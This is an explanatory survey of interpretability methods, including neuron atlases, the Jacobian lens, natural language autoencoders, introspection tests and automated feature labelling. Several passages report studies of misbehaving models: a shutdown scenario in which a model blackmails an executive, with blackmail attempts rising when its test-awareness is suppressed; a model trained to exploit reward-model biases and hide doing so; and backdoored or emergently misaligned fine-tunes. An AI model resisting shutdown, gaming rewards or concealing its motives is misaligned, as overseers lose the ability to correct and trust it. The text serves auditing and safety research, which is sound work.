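A gated neuron has separate vectors for detecting a concept and for acting on it, which is useful because vectors that detect a concept well often steer the model badly. In a companion study, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) tested whether these vectors are good enough for safety work. A Claude agent or a simple similarity search chose the neurons, using the passages that activated them most, their automated descriptions and the words their outputs made more likely. Neither method used a trained dictionary or labelled examples.

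The chosen neurons generally detected harmful text better than keyword or similarity searches, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples, so training a probe is still usually the better choice when labels are available. For steering, the neurons' output vectors needed no training and did about as well as trained methods, although simple prompting had beaten all the trained methods in AxBench.

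Neurons may be most useful when nobody knows what to look for. Shone and Dunlap compared each neuron in models fine-tuned to have a hidden flaw with the same neuron in the original model. Some models had a backdoor, where a particular trigger sets off bad behaviour. Others showed *emergent misalignment*, where training on a narrow kind of bad behaviour makes a model behave badly in general, or *subliminal learning*, where a model picks up a trait from another model's seemingly unrelated output. The comparison helped an auditor find the hidden behaviour. Fine-tuning mostly reused functions the neurons already had, so descriptions written for the original model could remain useful for the fine-tuned models.

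They made a similar comparison on models trained to forget hazardous cybersecurity knowledge. Most of the unlearning methods they tested seem to hide the knowledge instead of removing it, and the ones that generalised appear to work somewhat like a backdoor. A model's wrong answers are therefore poor evidence that the corresponding entry can be deleted from an atlas.

### What superposition still explains

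The late-2026 studies concentrate on strong activations, where neurons look cleanest. Under superposition, much of a concept could be spread thinly over many neurons, each only weakly active. Goodfire's ablation tests this directly, because removing weak activations would then do a lot of damage. It did little damage in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. The dense Gemma models had to keep between a fifth and two fifths of their neurons, so thinly spread concepts are more plausible in them.

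A concept can also depend on many neurons without being the main concept any of them represents. Suppose ten neurons each add a vector of length one, with a component of 0.3 along a direction for deception. Together they move the activation three units in that direction, but none of them would be labeled "deception", so a search through the atlas would miss the concept. If such combinations are common, most SAE features should have no closely matching neuron, as Templeton and colleagues found in Claude 3 Sonnet.

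According to a summary in *David Africa's Shortform* (Africa, 2026), Cammarata found the opposite, that sparse autoencoders mostly recovered copies of existing neurons. The two findings may concern different activations. Templeton and colleagues trained their autoencoders on the residual stream, where the outputs of many neurons add up. An autoencoder trained on the neurons' own activations could easily learn features that look more like the neurons.

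Evidence from older image models more clearly supports using combinations of neurons. *Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability* compared the neurons of AlexNet, an early image classifier, with its principal components, the directions along which its activations vary most. The components captured more of what the network does and were easier to understand. Cammarata could reply that AlexNet belongs to the generation of networks whose architecture he blames for messy neurons, so repeating the comparison on a current language model would be more informative.

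Linsefors (2026), in *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, takes a position between the two camps, expecting something like superposition in the residual stream but not in the neurons of a well-trained model that is using its full capacity. The stream needs compression far more because so many neurons write to it. Superposition in both places would cause too much interference, and correcting the errors would probably take more resources than the superposition saved. Linsefors also cites VPD, a method that splits a model's weights into components and found fewer live components than neurons in the MLPs. If MLPs computed in superposition, we would expect more components than neurons, assuming VPD finds them all.

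If Linsefors is right, an atlas needs more than one kind of unit. Neurons would be the natural entries for what an MLP computes, but the concepts that accumulate in the residual stream would still need directions or SAE features. The entry for each direction or feature could list the neurons that write to it, with the sign and size of their contributions, so that a concept carried by ten neurons would have its own entry.

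## Turning activations into words

Directions in the residual stream and SAE features don't come with names, so someone has to name each one based on the texts that activate it. Other methods skip this step and translate an activation directly into language, either as a ranked list of words or as a few paragraphs of prose.

### The logit lens and the Jacobian lens

The simplest of these methods is the logit lens, which applies the unembedding matrix to an activation from an earlier layer, as if the layers in between did nothing. This is reasonable in late layers, because most of what is in the residual stream stays there until the end, but it fails in early layers. Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 a prompt whose answer, "red", depended on first identifying Mars. The logit lens returned both words in the later layers, but before 58 percent of the model's depth it returned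 fragments such as "vah" and "valea".

One reason the logit lens can misread a middle layer is that later layers can change the direction that represents a concept. Suppose a middle layer represents France with (1, 0), and later layers turn this into (0, 1), the unembedding vector for "France". If the unembedding vector for "car" is (1, 0), the logit lens will decode the middle layer's vector for France as "car".

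The Jacobian lens, or J-lens, corrects for this by estimating what the later layers do. Suppose a researcher adds a small vector δ to the activation h at position t. The final activation at position t′, which can be t itself or any later position, then changes by approximately

[∂h_final(t′) / ∂h(t)] × δ

The matrix in brackets, the *Jacobian*, gives the rate at which each entry of the final activation changes with each entry of h. In the example, it would turn (1, 0) into (0, 1), and the lens would output "France".

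A Jacobian from a single prompt can mislead because it mixes the concept with how the model uses it in that prompt. Suppose that strengthening a direction raises the logit of "spider" by 1 in every context. In one context out of ten, a question about how many legs the animal has, it also raises the logit of "eight" by 5. A lens built from that context alone would label the direction "eight". The average effect over all ten contexts is 1 for "spider" and 0.5 for "eight", so an averaged lens would label it "spider".

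Gurnee and colleagues therefore average over 1,000 prompts of 128 tokens each, and over all pairs of positions t and t′ within them:

J = average of ∂h_final(t′) / ∂h(t)

This gives one matrix J for each layer. If U is the unembedding matrix and "norm" is the model's usual rescaling step, the readout is

scores(h) = softmax(U × norm(J × h))

The logit lens is the special case in which J leaves every vector unchanged. A token's score depends mainly on the dot product of h with the token's row in the matrix UJ. Researchers can add, remove or swap these rows, called *J-lens vectors*, like any other concept vectors.

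On the Mars prompt, the J-lens listed "color", then "Mars", then "red" in progressively later layers. When Claude Opus 4.5 was given "calc: ( 4 + 17 ) * 2 + 7 =", the lens gave 21 first, 42 a little later, and 49 only in the last few layers, which is the order the calculation requires.

An older method, the tuned lens, also fits a map for each layer, but trains it to predict the model's final output. On the Mars prompt, it jumped to "red" at 38 percent of the model's depth. Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher at Google DeepMind who reviewed the study at Anthropic's request, offers an explanation in *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper* (2026). A map fitted to final outputs learns everything that later layers usually infer from a concept. A Jacobian measures the effect of an infinitesimal change, which is too small to trigger those inferences, so it reflects what is in the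 activation at that point.

### A small part of the activation

A model's vocabulary has more tokens than the residual stream has dimensions, so combinations of J-lens vectors can build practically any activation. To say something informative, one has to limit how many of them to use. Gurnee and colleagues write each activation as

h = a₁v₁ + a₂v₂ + … + aₖvₖ + r

where the v's are J-lens vectors, no a is negative, k is usually at most 25, and r is the remainder. The *J-space* is the set of all points that such sums can reach without a remainder.

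In Sonnet 4.5, the J-space part accounted for at most 10 percent of the variance in the activations. It held readable content only between about 38 and 92 percent of the model's depth. In earlier layers the readouts were mostly noise, and in later layers they became predictions of the next token. Within that range, about 25 J-lens vectors were typically active at once.

The lens's top 25 words do not necessarily represent 25 separate concepts. Gurnee and colleagues had the model read lists of 80 words and checked which of them ranked among the lens's top 25 at each comma. When the words were unrelated, about six of those already read appeared across all the layers in the band, but only one or two appeared at any single layer. When the words came from one category, nearly all 80 appeared within the first few items, including words the model had not yet read. The model was probably representing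 the category, which the lens could show only as individual members. An atlas built from lens readouts would need to merge these words into a single entry.

The J-space influences what the model says much more than its size suggests. Gurnee and colleagues made ordinary concept vectors from prompts such as "Tell me about lightning" and split each one into its J-space part, which held 6 to 7 percent of the variance, and the rest. Then they asked the model to think of, say, a sport and name it, and swapped the chosen sport for another. Swapping the J-space parts put the new sport among the model's five most likely answers in 59 percent of trials, compared with 5 percent for swapping the rest, rescaled to the same length.

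The lens picks out vectors by their effect on words, which makes this result less surprising. Better evidence comes from concepts that the model uses without naming them. Completing "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is" requires the concept of a spider. Swapping the J-lens vector for "spider" with the one for "ant" changed the model's answer from 8 to 6. Across 50 prompts of this kind, swaps produced the expected new answer 70 percent of the time in Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, and 54 percent of the time in the smaller Haiku 4.5.

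The model can also use one vector for several purposes. Replacing the "France" vector with the "China" vector changed the model's answers about the country's capital, language and continent. Across 16 such questions about countries, months, animals and numbers, such swaps worked in 76 of 192 trials, and in 101 at double strength. Most failures involved concepts whose J-lens vectors were only weakly active before the swap, especially number words. Either the model handles small numbers outside the J-space or it represents them with vectors that differ from those of the number tokens.

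### Spanish, French and what needs the J-space

A concept can be present in the J-space without playing any part in the model's current task. Gurnee and colleagues gave Sonnet 4.5 Spanish passages that never named the language, and swapped the J-lens vectors for "Spanish" and "French" while the model read the question that followed. The swap changed its answer about the passage's language to French, its example of a famous author in that language from Gabriel García Márquez to Victor Hugo, and its word for "hello" from "Hola" to "Bonjour". But when asked to continue the passage, the model still wrote fluent Spanish, and it still detected when a French sentence had been inserted into the text.

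The word "Spanish" appeared in the lens about equally often in all of these tasks, and the pattern held across eight passages in different languages. Hugging Face's *J-Space* describes this as two routes for using the same fact, only one of which is disrupted by the swap. An atlas entry for "Spanish" would therefore have to list the tasks that changing the vector affected, along with a second representation, not yet located, for writing the language.

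Sonnet 4.5 can continue a text whose lines are all about the same width, which requires some record of how many characters each line contains. However, no numbers appeared in the lens while the model did this, and swapping the vectors for numbers in the forties with those for numbers in the sixties did not move the line breaks. When the researchers asked the model for the length of a line, numbers appeared at twenty positions in the prompt, and the same swap changed the answer from 46 to 65.

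Gurnee and colleagues tested what depends on the J-space as a whole by removing the ten most active J-lens vectors at every position over a band of layers. They kept the vector for any token already among the ten most likely next words, so that the model could still produce the word it was about to say. Over the widest band, accuracy on two-step questions like the one about the spider fell from nearly perfect to nearly zero. Performance on translation, summaries, analogies, sonnets and decoding a simple cipher fell well below that of an intact Haiku 4.5. The removal barely affected performance on multiple-choice exams, judging whether a review is positive, judging grammar and copying an answer out of a passage.

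The loss in performance varied within both factual and reasoning tasks. Scores fell sharply on TriviaQA, where the model must state facts in its own words, but not on a multiple-choice test of knowledge. On school mathematics problems, scores fell much less when the model wrote out its working than when it had to answer directly, presumably because it could store intermediate results in the text.

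Gurnee and colleagues liken the J-space to the "global workspace" that one theory of consciousness places in the human brain, but take no position on whether Claude has subjective experience. The commentary *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace* (2026) calls the finding a landmark in consciousness research because it gives researchers a version of the workspace hypothesis they can test mechanically.

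### Nanda's replication

Nanda and two research trainees, Camila Blank and Agam Bhatia, rebuilt the J-lens on Qwen 3.6 27B, an open model, using only 25 prompts. Results were mixed in the details:

| Experiment | Result in Qwen |
|---|---|
| Swapping the item the model is about to name | Weak effect in the expected direction |
| Telling the model to keep a concept in mind | Moderate success |
| Finding distinct bands of layers | Similar bands, less clean |
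| Intermediate words in multilingual prompts | Replicated, for both reading and swapping |
| Two-step factual questions | Swaps worked, but swapping the answer itself worked better |
| Planned rhymes and multi-step arithmetic | Failed |

Nanda thinks mistakes in the setup or Qwen's weaker abilities could explain the failures, but still considers the core claims replicated.

The two-step questions are the main evidence that the lens finds steps in a chain of reasoning. Nanda's rival explanation is that "Paris" might be roughly "France" plus a direction for capital cities. Swapping "France" for "China" would then push "Paris" towards "Beijing" even if the model never reasoned from a country to its capital. If so, swapping the countries and swapping the capitals should work at about the same depth. In Claude, swapping the intermediate concept took effect about 17 percent earlier than swapping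 the answer, which persuaded Nanda. The rival explanation has not been ruled out in Qwen, perhaps because the only questions Qwen could answer were too easy.

Nanda is also doubtful about experiments in which the model writes at length after an intervention. In one, Sonnet 4.5 played an email assistant that could avoid being shut down by blackmailing an executive. When Gurnee and colleagues removed the J-lens vectors for "fake", "fictional" and similar words, the share of responses that called the scenario a test fell from 71 to 3 percent, and attempts at blackmail rose from 0 to 13 out of 180. This suggests that the model had behaved better because it recognised the test. Nanda expects some real effect but considers the experiment confounded, because removing the vector for "fake" also makes the model less likely to write "fake", and leaving the test out of its written reasoning may by itself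 change what the model does.

Nanda would use the lens to come up with hypotheses during an investigation, and would expect many false alarms. But building a lens takes little compute. His team built one for a Qwen model with 397 billion parameters in about an hour, using four prompts and a machine with eight graphics processors.

### Concepts longer than one token

The J-lens can name a concept only if the model's vocabulary has a token for it. "Blackmail" shows up as "black", and "photosynthesis" as "phot". The contents of an atlas built this way would depend on how the developers happened to divide text into tokens.

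Nanda's team found a case of this in Qwen, whose vocabulary includes single tokens for whole Chinese phrases, including several that mean "what does this mean?" These tokens appeared in the lens when Qwen read verse, crossword clues, gibberish and other text whose genre was unclear. When the team subtracted the tokens' vectors, Qwen got worse at noticing wordplay. For example, when told that "a boiled egg every morning is hard to beat", it praised the nutritional value of eggs. The results are preliminary, and removing the vectors outright had little effect. If the effect is real, English-centred models may well have the same concept but lack a token that would let the J-lens find it.

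Gurnee and colleagues offer a partial remedy, the *template lens*. For each of about 12,700 common words, Claude wrote short passages that stop just before the word would naturally appear. The researchers averaged the activations at the stopping point and computed

t = (Σ + λI)⁻¹ (μ_word − μ_all)

This is a difference of means, corrected for how activations ordinarily vary (Σ is their covariance, and λ is a small number that keeps the calculation stable). The template lens could read the whole word "blackmail". Swapping the template for Tchaikovsky with the one for Beethoven changed the model's answer for the nationality of the composer of *Swan Lake* from Russian to German. Swapping the fragments "tch" and "beeth" could not do this. But each word takes a few hundred runs of the model, someone has to choose the words in advance, and the template lens, like the tuned lens, tends to skip to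 the answer.

A list of words, however long, doesn't show how the concepts fit together. For example, "spider", "legs" and "eight" could come from a question about spiders or from a statement about a spider that has lost a leg.

### Natural language autoencoders

A natural language autoencoder (NLA) produces sentences instead. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, May 2026) describes NLAs trained for three Claude models. An NLA consists of two language models that both start as copies of the model under study.

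The first, the describer, receives a fixed prompt asking it to explain a vector. One token in the prompt is a placeholder, and the researchers replace its initial vector with the activation they want to read. The describer then writes a few short paragraphs. The second model, the rebuilder, consists of the same network up to the layer that the activation came from. It reads only the description and tries to reproduce the activation. Training minimises the average of

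‖h − rebuilder(description)‖²

The idea is that a description from which one can recover the activation must contain most of the information in it.

At first the copies cannot do this, because the describer has never been given an activation in place of a word. The researchers therefore had Claude Opus 4.5 summarise many unfinished texts, focusing on what a model would need to continue them. They trained the describer to produce these summaries from activations, and the rebuilder to produce activations from the summaries. After this training, the pair's reconstructions explained about 30 to 40 percent of the variance in the activations.

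Joint training then improved the describer and the rebuilder together. The rebuilder learns by ordinary regression, because we can compute exactly how to adjust it to reduce the error. We can't do this for the describer because it chooses discrete words, so it learns by trial and error. In the open-model version, it writes several descriptions of the same activation, and training makes it more likely to write the ones that led to better reconstructions. A penalty discourages it from drifting too far from its earlier way of writing. The finished NLAs explained 60 to 80 percent of the variance in the activations.

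This objective does not reward truth or even readability, so the two models could in principle develop a private code. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues looked for one by paraphrasing the descriptions, shuffling their paragraphs and translating them into French before passing them to the rebuilder. Reconstruction got only slightly worse, so most of the information seems to be in the ordinary meaning of the text.

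The researchers also checked whether descriptions recovered facts that the activations should contain, such as a user's occupation when the conversation made it clear. Scores on five such tests rose during training, though sometimes only slightly. On one, the NLA for Claude Opus 4.6 went from 83 to 86 percent, so most of its ability came from the summaries it had started with. A model that read the original text instead of the activations would also do well on all five.

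A more convincing case came from an early version of Opus 4.6 that sometimes answered English prompts in Russian or another language. NLA descriptions of one such conversation kept mentioning Russian long before the reply, and even before the user's message mentioned vodka. When the researchers changed "vodka" to "champagne", the model still replied in Russian. This suggested that it had learned to guess a user's "real" language from faint clues. The descriptions weren't proof by themselves, but they led the researchers to suspect that someone had translated the prompts in some training examples into English and left the responses in the original language. The researchers then found such examples in the data.

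Researchers can also steer a model by editing a description. They pass the original and edited versions through the rebuilder, subtract one activation from the other, and add the difference to the model. Opus 4.6 had planned to end a couplet with "rabbit", and changing rabbits to mice in the description made it rhyme on "mouse" or "house" about half the time. The edit may simply have promoted the word "mouse". In another test, the system prompt offered a reward for even numbers while the user asked for an odd one, and Opus usually gave an even one. Changing "rewarded" to "penalised" in the description made odd numbers more common than adding a random vector did, although the edit contained no number to promote. The set-up is fragile, however, and the model's preference for even numbers did not seem to reproduce through Anthropic's public interface.

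### An audit, and what descriptions invent

The most demanding test was an auditing benchmark. Researchers had given a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 a secret motive in two steps. They first trained it on documents about a fictitious Oxford study, which listed 52 biases in the reward models that developers use to score responses in training. One supposed bias was that reward models gave higher scores to recipes with chocolate. They then trained it to exploit most of these biases and hide that it was doing so. An AI agent had to go beyond noticing odd habits, such as adding chocolate to recipes, and discover their root cause, which was that the model was knowingly exploiting documented biases.

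Agents that could only talk to the model and use an NLA sometimes succeeded, even though the agents had not seen the fictitious documents and the NLA had not been trained on them. SAEs trained on the same kind of generic text did not reliably help. They had features for individual habits, including one for chocolate in recipes, but none for the idea that connected the habits. NLAs also raised the success rate of agents that could search all the model's training data. They did not help agents that could search only the pretraining text, which included the fictitious documents, because those agents often found the Oxford study almost immediately. NLAs did not help agents find significantly more of the habits.

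The describer might have been repeating what it had learned in training instead of describing the activation, since it began as a copy of the model under audit and the Oxford study was already in its weights. NLAs trained on a later layer provide some evidence against this. Their descriptions often mentioned the individual biases but not reward models, which fits earlier work that found a feature for reward-model bias only in earlier layers. If the describer were only repeating its training, the choice of layer should have made less difference. This result also means that an atlas built with an NLA for one layer can miss concepts that an NLA for another layer would find.

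Some descriptions contain made-up details. For a text about Korean historical records, one description named a particular chronicle that the text didn't mention. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found a substantial rate of false claims about the input, which more training did not reduce. Broad claims about a text's theme were true more often than names and quotations, and claims that recurred in the descriptions of neighbouring tokens were more likely to be true. Deleting a true claim usually hurt the reconstruction more than deleting a false one, but the difference was too noisy to show whether a single claim was true.

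These checks work only for claims that anyone can compare with the text, such as "the passage concerns the Joseon dynasty". Auditors care most about claims that nobody can look up, such as whether a model suspects that it is being tested. The researchers did show that such suspicions appeared in the descriptions more often for evaluations than for ordinary use. On 10 of 16 evaluations, the descriptions suggested awareness in more than 5 percent of transcripts, and on seven of these the model never mentioned a test in its own words. But on the blackmail scenario the descriptions showed less awareness than the model's written reasoning, partly because the researchers had sampled only 50 tokens from each long response. Auditors can use these figures to rank evaluations by how suspicious they make a model, but not to measure how strongly it believes anything.

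The compute required also limits the method. Joint training for Gemma-3-27B took a day and a half on two machines with eight GPUs each, and every activation requires a description of about 500 tokens. Neuronpedia's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) lets anyone try NLAs for one layer of a Gemma model and one layer of a Llama model, with a warning that explanations can be wrong. Researchers building an atlas could use an NLA to suggest concepts in a few puzzling transcripts, then test each concept with the usual probes and interventions.

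### Asking the model what it notices

Researchers could also try asking the original model about its concepts, instead of the describer, which is a retrained copy. Ordinary questions can't settle whether a model has access to its own concepts, because its training data includes many human descriptions of thinking that it could imitate. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2026) addressed this problem by putting a known concept into a model's activations and checking whether the model could report it.

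In one example, Lindsey recorded the activations for a text in capital letters and subtracted those for a control text to get a vector. He told Claude Opus 4.1 that researchers might inject a "thought" into its activations, and asked whether it noticed one. With the vector added, the model said yes and linked the thought to loudness or shouting. Without the vector, it said it detected nothing. Such control trials are essential because without them, a model that always claimed to notice something would look introspective.

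The model reported the injection before it had written anything that could have given the concept away. It therefore could not have inferred the injection from its own text, as a steered model might after writing a few sentences about shouting. The yes-or-no question guards against another shortcut. If the researcher had asked "What are you thinking about?", a vector for love could have pushed the model to finish the sentence "I am thinking about" with "love". To say that it notices an unexpected thought, the model needs some further representation of its own state. Lindsey calls this evidence indirect and did not locate any such representation.

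Opus 4.1 and Opus 4 detected and named the injected concept about 20 percent of the time, and only at the best layer and strength. Other models did worse. Even when the models named the right concept, they often added details nobody can verify, such as that the thought felt "overly intense". An atlas built this way would miss about four out of five concepts, even under ideal conditions.

Another experiment tested whether models consult their activations without being told to. Lindsey inserted the word "bread" into Opus 4.1's response where it made no sense, then asked the model about it. The model called it an accident. When Lindsey also added a vector for bread to the activations before that point, the model accepted the word as intended. It seems to check what it was representing earlier. This ability was most sensitive to a different layer than the ability to notice injected thoughts,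 so the two probably rely on different mechanisms.

Gurnee and colleagues, whose study Lindsey supervised, later ran an easier version of the experiment on Sonnet 4.5. They began the model's reply with a claim to have detected a thought, so the model only had to name it. It named the injected concept in most trials. When nothing was injected, the prewritten claim was a false alarm and the model's most likely answer was "elephant", so this version can only test naming. Vectors from the J-space led the model to name the concept correctly, while the parts of concept vectors outside the J-space rarely did, even at several times the strength. When the researchers disabled the 1 percent of attention heads that best pass J-space contents between positions, the rate of correct reports fell from 54 to 9 percent.

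In a forum comment, Viswanath describes a similar result from injecting one concept inside a model's J-space and another outside it. The model named only the first, while an NLA described both and gave no false positives in four kinds of control. This is a single informal experiment with artificial injections, but it suggests that a separate describer can identify concepts that the model cannot report.

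Asking a model about its internal state can also change that state. While Sonnet 4.5 was breaking lines at the right width, the J-lens showed no numbers. They appeared only when a question required the count. If the model then correctly answers "46", it is reporting a number that the question brought into the J-space, so the answer is little evidence of the form in which the model kept track of the line while writing.

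## Writing and checking the descriptions

A natural language autoencoder describes one activation in one text, but an atlas needs a description of each unit that holds across many texts. A dictionary with a million features is too large for people to label by hand, so researchers use language models both to write the descriptions and to check them.

### The labelling loop

The usual procedure grew out of the OpenAI project on neurons that Cammarata started. Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024), in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, built an open-source version for SAE features. It has three steps:

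1. Run the model on a large sample of text, here 10 million tokens, and record where each feature is active.
2. Show another model (Llama 3.1 70B) 40 short passages that activate the feature, with the active tokens marked, and ask it for a brief description.
3. Give a scoring model only the description, and test how well it predicts the feature's activity on other passages.

The choice of passages in the second step strongly affects the description. For one feature, the passages with the strongest activations led to a description about buffers that separate or protect things. Passages from the feature's whole range of activations showed that it also responded to "buff" and to "Buffy", the television character. The wider description raised the scoring model's accuracy from 74 to 93 percent.

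Descriptions based on a wider sample of passages scored better on average, but the wider sample sometimes hid the pattern. For one feature, the strongest passages were plainly about food, and the description based on them was 89 percent accurate. The description based on the wider sample was a vague statement about prepositions, articles and quantities, and it was 54 percent accurate, barely better than guessing. People building an atlas could write both descriptions for each feature and keep the one that scores higher.

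### Scores for a description

The accuracies above are *detection* scores. The scoring model takes whole passages and predicts which ones activate the unit. When half the passages activate the unit, guessing scores 50 percent.

*Simulation* is more demanding. The scoring model predicts the unit's activation at every token, and the score is the correlation between the predictions s and the real activations a:

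r = Σ(sᵢ − s̄)(aᵢ − ā) / √(Σ(sᵢ − s̄)² × Σ(aᵢ − ā)²)

Here s̄ and ā are the averages. Suppose a violin feature has the activations (0, 0, 0, 8) on "She tuned her violin". A prediction of (0, 0, 0, 10) scores 1, because the score doesn't depend on scale. A prediction of (0, 10, 0, 10), which wrongly includes "tuned", scores 0.58.

*Fuzzing* tests the same ability with less compute. The scoring model receives passages with some tokens marked and judges whether the marks fit the description. When Paulo and colleagues compared the scores with people's ratings of 81 descriptions, fuzzing agreed most closely (rank correlation 0.69), followed by simulation (0.60) and detection (0.59).

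Comparing two scores can show what is wrong with a description. One feature was active on "is" in phrases like "This is needed because", and its description mentioned verbs that link a subject to more information. The description scored 0.90 on fuzzing but only 0.43 on detection. It identified the right kind of word but included too little about the contexts in which the feature was active.

Another test uses the description to write new text. In *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions*, Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues (2025) had a model write five sentences that should activate the feature and five that should not. A description passed if the first five produced a higher average activation than the other five.

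A poor description can do well on all of these tests. As an invented example, suppose a feature responds to any mention of a violin, and most strongly to violin concertos. Each test below uses 100 passages that activate it and 100 that do not. Among passages from the feature's whole range, 40 in 100 concern concertos, and one random passage in 100 mentions another instrument. The table shows detection accuracy, in percent:

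| Description | Strongest passages against random text | Whole range against random text | Whole range against text about other instruments |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Musical instruments" | 99.5 | 99.5 | 50 |
| "Violin concertos" | 100 | 70 | 70 |
| "Violins" | 100 | 100 | 100 |

All three descriptions do very well on the easiest test. The narrow one fails only when the test includes weaker activations, and the broad one fails only when the other passages are similar to the activating ones. Both would probably pass the writing test too. With "musical instruments", one sentence about a violin among the five could raise the average enough.

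Paulo and colleagues suggest taking the difficult passages from features with similar vectors. They cite earlier work in which many existing descriptions could not distinguish a feature from its close neighbours. Goodfire's 95 percent accuracy for neuron descriptions also comes from a comparison with random text.

### Describing what a unit does to the output

Even a perfect account of what activates a unit can leave out its effect on the model's output. Gur-Arieh and colleagues describe a feature that is active on text about business and competition, but strengthening it makes the model more likely to write about war. The feature seems to promote "war" in phrases such as "trade war" and "bidding war", which nobody could learn from the activating passages alone. Someone who steered with a feature labelled "business competition" would not expect it to make the model write about war.

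Two methods describe a feature's effect on the model's output. The first applies the logit lens to the feature's vector to find the tokens it makes most and least likely, then gives those tokens to a model that writes the description. The second strengthens the feature while the model processes 32 random prompts and records which tokens' logits change most. Both take little compute because neither requires searching millions of tokens for passages that activate the feature.

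To check a description against the output, the researchers strengthened the feature, had the model write several texts, and did the same for two random features. A judge model then had to pick the set of texts that matched the description, so guessing would succeed a third of the time.

Across about 12,000 features and neurons from four models, descriptions based on activating text did better on the writing test, and descriptions based on output did better on the steering test. The largest gaps were 15 to 30 percentage points. Combining the two kinds of evidence usually gave the best results on both tests. For Gemma 2, the combinations beat the best single method by 6 to 10 percent. The steering test is noisy, and even the best methods matched only about two thirds of residual-stream features and no more than half of MLP features to their texts.

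The researchers also compared the two kinds of description by hand for 100 features that had passed both tests. The descriptions were similar for 41. For 23, they covered different aspects that made sense together, and for another 23 the output description was a more general version of the other. The remaining 13 had no clear connection. An atlas with a single label per feature would therefore often lose information, even for features that are relatively easy to describe.

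Output descriptions can also help with features that no sampled text activates. Gur-Arieh and colleagues used the favoured and disfavoured tokens to write prompts for 1,850 supposedly dead features, and activated 62 percent of those in the residual stream and 9 percent of those in MLPs. Most of the successful prompts contained only a start-of-text marker and one other token. These prompts show that the features can be active, but are weak evidence that they do anything in ordinary writing.

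Some features may have a simple description only in terms of their effect on the model's output. Paulo and colleagues found a feature that made a model write words about reputation, although the passages that activated it had no simple pattern. In one layer of Gemma 2 9B, features with low fuzzing scores tended to have slightly higher scores for descriptions of their effects. A low score on activating text is therefore a poor reason to drop a feature from an atlas. Effects can also be hard to put into words, since a feature that tracks position in a text may not favour any particular token.

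### Agents that run experiments

In the ordinary loop, the describing model gets a fixed set of passages. If they all mention violins, they don't show whether the feature also responds to cellos. An agent could test this by writing a passage about a cello and running it through the network, then revise its description. Paulo and colleagues mention an earlier agent that worked this way on neurons in vision models, and Tigges and colleagues used agents for their neuron atlas.

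A simpler improvement is to write several descriptions and keep the one with the best simulation score. Transluce, a research organisation, did this for neurons in Llama 3.1 8B. In tests by Gur-Arieh and colleagues, Transluce's descriptions were the best at predicting what activates a neuron, but output-based descriptions did better on the steering test. An agent that experiments only with inputs would probably have the same weakness, so it should also strengthen the unit and read what the model writes.

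Better labelling might also change which units look interpretable. Paulo and colleagues found that neurons scored well below SAE features, even when only the most active neurons on each token were counted. The Goodfire study's results were more favourable to neurons, but it used agents to describe them, used a newer model and focused on strong activations. A fair comparison would have the same agents describe neurons and features from the same layer, and test both on the whole range of activations.

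### The cost of a million labels

Paulo and colleagues estimated that describing a million features with Llama 3.1 70B would cost $200, or 0.02 cents each. They also gave prices for scoring 100,000 features on 100 passages each. Multiplying those by ten gives the cost of a million checked descriptions:

| Step | Published price | Cost for one million features |
|---|---|---|
| Writing the descriptions | $200 per million | $200 |
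| Detection scores | $588 per 100,000 | $5,880 |
| Fuzzing scores | $676 per 100,000 | $6,760 |
| Total | | $12,840 |

This comes to about 1.3 cents per feature, nearly all of it for checking. The estimate for writing may be too low, though correcting it would hardly change the total. Forty passages of 32 tokens contain 1,280 tokens per feature, which would cost about $440 per million features at the price per token that the scoring figures imply.

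The choice of test and scoring model affects the cost much more. Simulation would cost $36,000 with the same Llama model and the cheaper of two methods, or about $2.2 million with Claude 3.5 Sonnet and the slower method. These estimates use 2024 prices and exclude the computation needed to collect activations. At one dollar per feature, an agent would cost a million dollars, so it makes sense to reserve agents for features that score badly in the cheap tests or matter for safety.

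### Chess concepts from AlphaZero

All of these methods assume that a suitable description exists in ordinary language. But a system that exceeds human ability may use concepts that people have no words for. Chess is a good place to look for such concepts, because AlphaZero, a program from Google DeepMind, learned the game without human examples and plays better than any person.

*Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess* (Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues, 2025) studied another chess model, a transformer that plays at grandmaster level. Its early layers encoded human concepts such as control of the centre with up to 85 percent accuracy, but its deeper layers encoded them with only 50 to 65 percent. The deeper layers may use unfamiliar concepts, but low scores for familiar concepts don't show what has replaced them.

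Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, searched for the unfamiliar concepts directly. AlphaZero explores many possible sequences of moves before it chooses one. The researchers took the activations along the chosen sequence, z⁺, and along inferior ones, z⁻, and looked for a vector v with few non-zero entries such that

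v·z⁺ ≥ v·z⁻ at every step

The vector then represents something that the chosen plan increases or preserves better than the alternatives do. A reversed version finds things the plan avoids. To favour advanced ideas, the researchers used positions where two late versions of AlphaZero disagreed about the best move.

Most of the resulting vectors were useless or familiar, so the researchers filtered them twice. They first trained an earlier version of AlphaZero on positions that exemplified each concept, and checked whether it then chose better moves in new positions of the same kind. This test removed 97.6 percent of the concepts. A second test, of whether each vector was easier to rebuild from activations on AlphaZero's games than from activations on human games, removed 27.1 percent of the rest. About 17 of every 1,000 candidates would pass both tests.

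Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, then tried to learn some of these concepts. Each worked on three or four concepts. They solved four puzzles per concept, studied AlphaZero's solutions to those puzzles, and then solved four new puzzles per concept. They received no name or explanation for any concept.

| Grandmaster | Solved before studying | Solved after studying |
|---|---|---|
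| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Together they improved from 25 to 47 percent. Performance rose on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on three and fell on two. The average gain was 0.85 puzzles per concept. Schut and colleagues report a standard error of 0.12, but the counts imply at least 0.3, so the gain is less certain than reported.

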